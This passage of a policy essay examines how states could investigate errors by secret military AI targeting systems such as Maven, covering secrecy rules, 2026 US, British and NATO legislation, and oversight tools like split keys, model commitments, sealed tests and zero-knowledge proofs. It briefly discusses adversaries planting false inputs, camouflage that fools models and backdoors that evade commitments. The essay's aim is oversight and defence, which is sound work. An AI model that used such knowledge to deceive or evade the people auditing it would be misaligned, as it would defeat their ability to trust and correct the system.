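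Agreed rules would give such calls more substance. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A state that accepts this rule cannot use "loss of control" as a complete excuse, because it would be admitting that it broke its promise. But Jiang warns that the two countries could use the same language about human control while allowing very different amounts of machine autonomy.

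These arrangements cover the United States and China, but NATO's main concern is Russia. They would still be a useful model for a channel with Moscow. Such a channel would need at least an agreed contact, a list of incidents to report and a way to confirm that a message is genuine.

### Acting on an uncertain finding

When staff can't tell whether an attack or a fault is responsible, the best responses are those that make sense in either case. Staff can isolate the suspect system on much weaker evidence than a public accusation would require. They should also check its recent warnings against independent sensors and suspend any automatic response that relies on it.

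Isolation is practical only if there is a backup to switch to. Kunertova recommends backup systems that staff have practiced using, and exercises with poor communications, ambiguous data and failing sensors. Practice matters because a small targeting cell that normally relies on Maven may struggle to do the same work by hand. Commanders should plan before a crisis for the backup to handle fewer targets.

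A good backup also deters attacks without the need for diagnosis. In the earlier example, a successful attack was worth 100 to the attacker. If NATO could switch to a backup quickly enough to reduce that to 20, the attacker's expected gain would be −5, even if the attacker knew the design and NATO's diagnosis was poor. The attacker would not face this loss if they could also disable the backup, so the backup should not share a database, power supply or supplier with the main system.

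While investigators work, NATO could then privately tell the other government what happened, ask whether one of its systems might have been involved, and request that it preserve its logs. This gives the government a chance to admit an accident without public embarrassment. It also warns a guilty government that NATO has noticed, which may lead it to destroy evidence or withdraw from the network. Investigators should therefore copy the records most likely to be lost before NATO makes contact, and NATO should ask about effects the other side could already see, without revealing how its analysts found them.

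If the damage continues, NATO can take stronger steps in stages. It might expel an intruder from its networks or jam a transmitter that is sending false signals, since both stop the harm and NATO can end them if the suspicion proves wrong. Retaliation against another state's territory is much harder to undo, so it should wait for a finding strong enough to show to allies, unless the delay would expose people to serious further harm.

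## Oversight of systems kept secret from adversaries

A state cannot show its allies that another state caused an error unless someone first examines the system that made it. Officials wrote most secrecy rules to keep out foreign spies, but the rules often also keep out their own country's inspectors, judges and legislators.

Reading classified material requires a security clearance and a "need to know": whoever controls the material must agree that the reader needs it for a particular job. An official can therefore refuse a log to an investigator who has the highest clearance. The Pentagon puts its most sensitive projects into special access programmes, which are compartments with their own lists of approved readers. It normally reports on these to the defence committees of Congress, but the defence secretary can waive the reports and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each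 committee. Compartments can also split the evidence. An investigator who has access to the model that mislabelled the farm lorries, but not to the satellite programme that photographed them, might be unable to check whether the model received an accurate image.

In an alliance, the state that supplies a secret normally decides who else may see it. In March 2003 American aircraft mistakenly fired on a British convoy in Iraq and killed Lance Corporal Matty Hull. The British defence ministry had a copy of the cockpit recording but would not show it in the coroner's court without American permission. The Americans gave permission only after The Sun published a leaked copy in February 2007. An inquiry into an error by NATO's version of Maven could need permission from several governments.

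Suppliers may also withhold a model's weights, training data and test results as trade secrets, even from the ministry that bought the model. American forces already have this problem with ordinary equipment, which they sometimes cannot repair because the manufacturer controls the technical data. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence authorisation act would both give the government broader rights to such data by default. The Senate draft does not settle how those rights would apply to subcontractors. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted in November that major repair reforms would survive the negotiations, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. For AI, such rights would help an investigator only if they covered weights and logs.

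The American government can invoke the state secrets privilege in court to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The leading case arose from a technical failure in October 1948, when a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. An engineer's daughter obtained a copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields, and contained very little about the secret equipment. A later court declined to reopen the case, partly because details about the aircraft might have been sensitive in 1953.

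### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secret institutions even harder to oversee. Overseers have to see inside two black boxes: the model, which even its developers cannot fully explain, and the secret institution that uses it.

Patel (2025), reviewing the book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, describes how this affects each overseer. Government lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal, but they struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, or whether an intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also be reluctant to investigate, because both American parties see AI as essential to competition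 with China.

Deeks mainly proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and require reports to Congress, modelled on those it receives about covert action and risky cyber operations. The law would also ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint congressional committee on AI. She wants the executive branch to practise "radical transparency" by explaining why it uses AI in military decisions and how it tests its data. She also suggests an independent board of experts with access to classified information.

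Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, supports much of this but points out that a covert operation is a separate event that officials can report, whereas a system that supports commanders may run all day. No committee could usefully read a notification for every target that Maven helped to strike in Iran, so Congress would have to choose which decisions or incidents to hear about. A rule that required reports of errors, such as a strike on the wrong building, would produce far fewer reports than one that covered every use of AI, and officials could report an error before they knew its cause.

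Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what they receive, and expects some public explanations to be boilerplate. These objections apply more strongly to reports than to inspections. A clearance gives an inspector access to the secret institution, but documents alone may explain little because the model is opaque. An inspector who can run a replay test can learn what influenced an answer without understanding every number in the model.

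Even with excellent access, the proposed board could stop working if the president can dismiss its members. Deeks suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, as a possible model. In January 2025 Trump removed that agency's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

Patel offers good evidence that some information about secret programmes can be made public. Congress required officials to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the public learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies obeyed the court. She also wants agencies to publish summaries of the lists of high-impact AI systems that an October 2024 presidential memorandum required. Agencies are now less likely to do this voluntarily, because in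 June 2026 Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

### American rules in December 2026

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in 2023. The directive requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. It does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, such as software that recommends targets. That software has received little scrutiny because, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, policymakers assumed that it preserved human judgement. The directive would require a special review for a missile that selected the farm lorries itself, but not for software whose recommendation led an officer to select them.

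Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were mine-seeking vehicles and missile interceptors, so the update he wants might not cover decision-support systems. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that it was already adaptable to new technology, and suggested that Congress could instead pass a law on the human role in decisions about force (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

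Congress has already created a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets this timetable:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard method for assessing models |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and pass its duties to a successor |

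The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of finishing each of the first three tasks. The law covers decision-support systems such as Maven, because its definition of a major system includes systems for military operations and planning.

But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a secret system that 20 analysts use to choose the most sensitive targets would not qualify. The team's required members come from offices that buy, develop or run AI, and one of the team's purposes is to enable rapid procurement. The defence secretary may add members from other offices, but the law does not require one from the inspector general's office or the operational testers. The assessment method must cover performance, documentation, testing and security, but the law's list does not require that investigators be able to find out why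 a system went wrong.

Other provisions of the 2026 act help in limited ways. According to Lawfare, some give Congress more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis, and others require intelligence agencies to track whether their AI systems are safe and lawful.

#### The 2027 bills

The 2027 act could close more of the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the version its cyber subcommittee presented in May 2026, would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force. The text names target development and operational planning, and calls for "auditability, traceability, and accountability".

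Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In traditional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work, while an AI system may combine the same considerations in a way nobody can follow. Retired general Bill Bender agreed that Congress should oversee such systems but worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

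The same House text would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. Staff and contractors could report in good faith without being punished, and the programme would need a way to get logs and model information quickly. An event would count as an incident if the system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits or came close to causing serious harm. Officials would sort incidents by whether they needed a response at the local, programme or department level.

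Congress would learn how many incidents there were, but not necessarily how many involved an adversary, a fault or a human mistake, because the reports would not have to sort incidents by cause. Adding a field for the finding and its degree of confidence would take little work, and after a few years it would give investigators a base rate for interference with military AI, which nobody has now.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Nobody can simply write down a learned model's logic, so the record-keeping requirement would work best if the Pentagon interpreted it as a duty to save what is needed to replay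 the model's decisions in a test.

None of this was law in early December. The House passed its bill, which included the incident programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but an attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in late November.

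The Pentagon already requires better records for AI-assisted software development. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September, its software projects must record which AI models and versions they used to write or test code, and approved AI coding services must let designated officials audit their use (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). The department could put the same terms in its contracts for targeting software.

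### Britain and NATO

The British defence ministry published the first part of its AI rules, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The rules apply to AI across the ministry, including decision-support systems and weapons. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee its projects' compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

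This is broader than the American directive, but it is internal policy, not law. The responsible officers also work for the organisations whose systems they oversee. That may help them stop a bad project early, but it may also make it hard for them to investigate one that their own superiors approved.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Traceability comes closest to the diagnostic capacity that Kunertova asks for. A year later, NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board with a representative from each member state and tasked it with writing a certification standard, which NATO hoped to have by the end of 2023.

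A certificate shows that a system met a standard before use, but it helps little when a certified system misidentifies farm lorries as an air-defence unit. The board's announced tasks are advice and standards, and NATO has announced no body that can seize logs from an allied headquarters or make a supplier run an old model. NATO's independent auditors can examine how its bodies spend money and whether a programme works, but investigating a strike through a performance audit would be slow.

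National policies also differ. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, Australia's coalition partners have three official formulations on AI targeting among them. Officers from different countries could work in the same headquarters, rely on the same wrong output and be held accountable under different rules.

### Fewer testers and less access since 2025

The Pentagon has lost many of the people needed to apply the rules. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons and software work in realistic conditions, from 94 people to 46. He said the cuts removed redundant work. The armed services do have their own testers, but those testers work for the services that want the systems, whereas the director's office reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The Pentagon then proposed cutting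 the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee would give this office the job of checking AI against "adaptive adversaries".

The congressional audit office, GAO, reviewed ten military AI projects for a report dated 14 October 2026. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The division that helps teams follow the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. This shortage is more troubling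 than the survey results because it applies to the whole department.

Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. An office can continue under an acting head, but someone who can be fired without warning is less free to publish an unwelcome finding.

Congress has had trouble getting answers about AI targeting, as the unpublished Minab inquiry shows. If a ministry does not answer, legislators can ask the supplier, but a new US order may block this. On 20 November Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency at once about any request from Congress about their government work. They must also withhold communications that the White House or agency considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to National Law Review's *New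 Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). Palantir and the companies whose models run in Maven are federal contractors, so the order would apply if Congress asked them about a wrong target.

The order's stated reason is that officials cannot discuss sensitive matters with companies if those discussions may reach Congress. This concern has some merit, because agencies may share less about a weakness if they expect to read about it in the press. But a log of a model's inputs and outputs is not a confidential discussion. The order also does not define its terms or provide for review of decisions to withhold information. In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman called the order "clearly unconstitutional". Courts may have to decide whether it is,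 especially once Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027.

Employees have more protection than their companies. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that federal law still protects contractors' staff who tell Congress about certain kinds of misconduct or serious dangers to public safety, though not in the intelligence agencies. An engineer who knows that Maven showed an outdated record might therefore be able to warn a committee even if the company could not. Oversight that relies on such a person works only if somebody notices the error and is willing to risk reporting it.

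### Cleared investigators outside the chain of command

A state can let a few trusted investigators see a secret system without letting them publish what they see. They need clearances before anything goes wrong, engineers who can run the model, and authority to take logs without permission from the unit they are investigating.

Britain has used this approach for accidents with secret equipment. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch is part of the defence ministry but outside the operational chain of command. After an F-35B stealth fighter fell into the Mediterranean from HMS Queen Elizabeth in November 2021, an inquiry found that a cover left in an engine intake had probably blocked its airflow. In August 2023 the ministry published a redacted report describing how the accident happened and which practices had allowed it, without disclosing the aircraft's secrets.

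An AI error would be harder to explain openly, because the explanation might be secret. An enemy gains nothing from learning that an engine cover was loose, but if they learned which marking made a model mistake lorries for launchers, they could use it to cause the same mistake.

Investigators can also lose access. American law lets the defence secretary stop an inspector general's investigation if it requires sensitive operational plans or intelligence and stopping it is necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, so the secretary cannot stop an investigation without Congress learning of it. Telling Congress does not, however, give investigators access to the logs.

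### Log copies and split keys

If an inspector already holds a copy of the logs, nobody can delete the evidence after an error, or delay an inquiry by arguing over access. But a store of logs from many headquarters would be a valuable target for spies. The inspector can reduce the risk by encrypting the copy and splitting the key.

A simple version of the method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and the ministry's computer picks a random slope of 3:

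$$y = 7 + 3x$$

It gives the ministry the point (1, 10), the inspector (2, 13) and a judge (3, 16), then deletes the line. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key where x is zero. One point alone is useless, because a line through it could have any value there. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the key completely from anyone with only one point.

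Splitting the key protects against both leaks and obstruction. In an invented example, each holder has a 5% chance of leaking its part and a 20% chance of refusing to help.

| Who can open the logs | Chance of a leak | Chance that nobody can open them |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 20% |
| Any two of three holders | 0.7% | 10% |

The figures assume that the three act independently. If one government appoints all three, they might refuse together. The logs also have to reach the inspector, so a missing daily delivery should itself prompt an inquiry.

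### Reporting deadlines

Reporting deadlines limit delay, which can protect an organisation almost as well as refusing to disclose. American law already requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. A similar rule for AI could require notice within 48 hours that a strike based on a system's output had hit the wrong target, a list of the explanations not yet ruled out after 30 days, and a finding after 180 days.

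The 30-day report should be allowed to call the cause undetermined, as long as it lists the missing evidence and who holds it. If investigators had to name a cause by the deadline, they would have an incentive to pick a convenient one, as the Navy did after the Iowa explosion.

A ministry can still ignore a deadline, but everyone can see when it does. Congress can also penalize officials who ignore one. The Senate's 2027 bill, according to Field, restricts travel by some Pentagon officials until they meet its requirements. This penalty is small, but senior officials notice it.

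### Testing in a sealed computer

When an inspector needs to know how a model behaves but does not need its weights, the supplier and inspector can load the model and the test inputs into a sealed computer that releases only the results. This keeps the model secret from the inspector and the test inputs secret from the supplier, so the supplier cannot train the model to pass.

Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for checking something secret without revealing it. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to measure plutonium from weapons inside a closed box and show only a green or red light. They never put it into service. Much of the difficulty was that inspectors needed to know the light came from a real measurement, and the host needed to know the equipment was not recording anything else.

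Some modern processors offer a partial solution. They encrypt the memory in a protected area, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it, and they sign a hash of the program running there. Both sides can check the hash to confirm that the program is the test they agreed on. But researchers have broken such protection several times. In October 2025 one team extracted secret keys from recent processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, though it needed physical access to the machine. A disconnected computer in a guarded room probably protects a secret military model better, with the protected processor as an additional check.

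Limiting the output reduces what can leak through the results. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers reveal at most 1,000 bits. That is far too little to copy a model with 13 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, which contains 208 billion bits. The results still need protection, because a few of those answers might show which camouflage pattern defeats the model, and an adversary would value that more than most of the weights.

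A sealed test also covers only the questions that somebody thought to include. An investigator looking for an unknown cause usually wants to change the input, look at the result and then decide what to try next, so the sealed computer has to allow this.

### Commitments

An inspector who receives a model in June may wonder whether it is the one that was running in March. A cryptographic commitment settles part of this question without revealing anything in March. The ministry combines the model file m with a long random number s, called a salt, and publishes the hash:

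$$c = H(s, m)$$

In this example the values are invented and far shorter than real ones.

| Date | What happens | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The ministry accepts version 4 of a model, picks the salt 8f2c and publishes the hash | 5d1e |
| 10 June | The system lists farm lorries as an air-defence unit | |
| 20 June | In a secure room, an inspector receives the salt and the model file and recalculates the hash | 5d1e if the file is version 4, or a97b if someone has changed it |

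The ministry cannot substitute a repaired model in June, because a real hash would be longer than 5d1e, and finding another file and salt that produce it would be practically impossible. The public hash also does not reveal the model.

If the ministry had hashed the model file without a salt, an adversary could hash each publicly available model and look for a match. A salt of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try. Changing the salt also lets the ministry publish a new commitment every Monday, whether or not the model has changed, so an adversary cannot tell when the model is updated.

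A commitment shows that the file existed on 1 March, but not that the system was using it on 10 June. Proving that requires the system to record a hash of the running model in each log entry. If the ministry commits only to the weights, it can still change the standing instructions or the database, so the commitment should cover those as well. The commitment also doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file on 1 March. The ministry can also claim to have lost the salt, so the inspector should hold a sealed copy from the start.

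### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Opening a commitment reveals the model to someone. A zero-knowledge proof lets one side convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls that look identical to him have different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is which colour.

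The ministry could prove that the AI model it committed to on 1 March labels a certain image "air-defence unit". An allied inspector without permission to see the weights could check the proof. If the proof showed that the committed model labels the image "lorries", but the label in the June log is "air-defence unit", then either something changed the output between the model and the log, or the system was running a different model or settings.

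Such proofs take a lot of computing. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang took just under 15 minutes to produce one for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which itself runs in moments. That proving time is acceptable for a few disputed outputs but slow for the hundreds of runs in a replay test. The proofs also usually replace a model's normal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the proven version may round differently from the one in the field.

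A zero-knowledge proof covers only the calculation. It cannot show that the image was real, that the training data was clean or that the fielded system used the committed model. It also cannot explain why the model gave its answer. An investigator looking for a hidden cause still has to explore the system, so these proofs are more useful for convincing allies who cannot have access than for replacing investigators.

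### The risk of leaks

Every extra reader, log and explanation is another way for secrets to get out, and people in positions of trust have leaked or sold them before. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working in counterintelligence at the FBI, which at one point asked him to help find a mole who was in fact Hanssen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people from background checks used to decide who could be trusted with secrets.

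The risk depends on how many people already have access. Let q be the chance that one reader leaks in a year, and n the number of readers. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), adding five investigators to a compartment of 20 people raises the yearly risk of a leak from 2.0% to 2.5%, an increase of a quarter. Adding them to a system that 500 people already know about raises it from 39.4% to 39.7%. The objection that investigators add to the risk of a leak is therefore fairly weak for widely used software like Maven, and much stronger for a small compartment.

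The risk also depends on what the readers see. An ordinary user sees one headquarters' work, while an inspector may see a list of every known failure. Such a list would be more useful to an adversary than the logs that Horvitz and colleagues worried about. Public summaries can also help an adversary. If an adversary planted five false reports in a year and NATO announced that it had found two cases of interference, the adversary would learn that three had probably gone unnoticed. To avoid this, NATO could publish the number of serious errors and the share with a known cause, and give the number of attacks only to cleared overseers.

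The options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What the overseer learns | What could leak | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared investigator | Potentially the full cause | Weaknesses, methods and anything else the investigator reads | The minister or agency that controls access |
| Log copy with a split key | What the system received and answered | Operations and sources, if enough key holders leak | Two of three key holders, or a unit that sends no logs |
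| Reporting deadline | That an error happened, and which explanations remain | Little, if the report goes to a cleared committee | The ministry, but the missed deadline is visible |
| Sealed test | How the model responds to chosen inputs | Test results, and the weights if the seal fails | Whoever supplies the model or the computer |
| Commitment | Whether a file is the one accepted earlier | Almost nothing before the ministry opens it | Whoever holds the file or the only copy of the salt |
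| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a stated calculation is correct | The statement itself | Whoever has to produce the proof |
| Public summary | Numbers and general causes | Clues about which attacks succeed | The officials who clear the text |

The oversight arrangements least likely to leak secrets also provide the least information about why a system failed. A ministry can publish a commitment on its website, but that won't help anyone work out why a model mistook lorries for launchers. To find that out, an investigator has to see the material the ministry most wants to protect. For a small compartment, it may be reasonable to clear only two investigators and require them to work inside the ministry's building. Refusing all access is harder to defend, because the smaller the compartment, the fewer people are in a position to notice errors.

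Someone outside the ministry should settle disputes about access. The Air Force's refusal in the B-29 case succeeded because no judge read the accident report. A judge with security clearance or a small parliamentary committee could read the disputed log in private, decide whether releasing it would be dangerous, and remove the details that would help an enemy. The ministry could still protect secrets, but it would have to justify the secrecy to that judge or committee.
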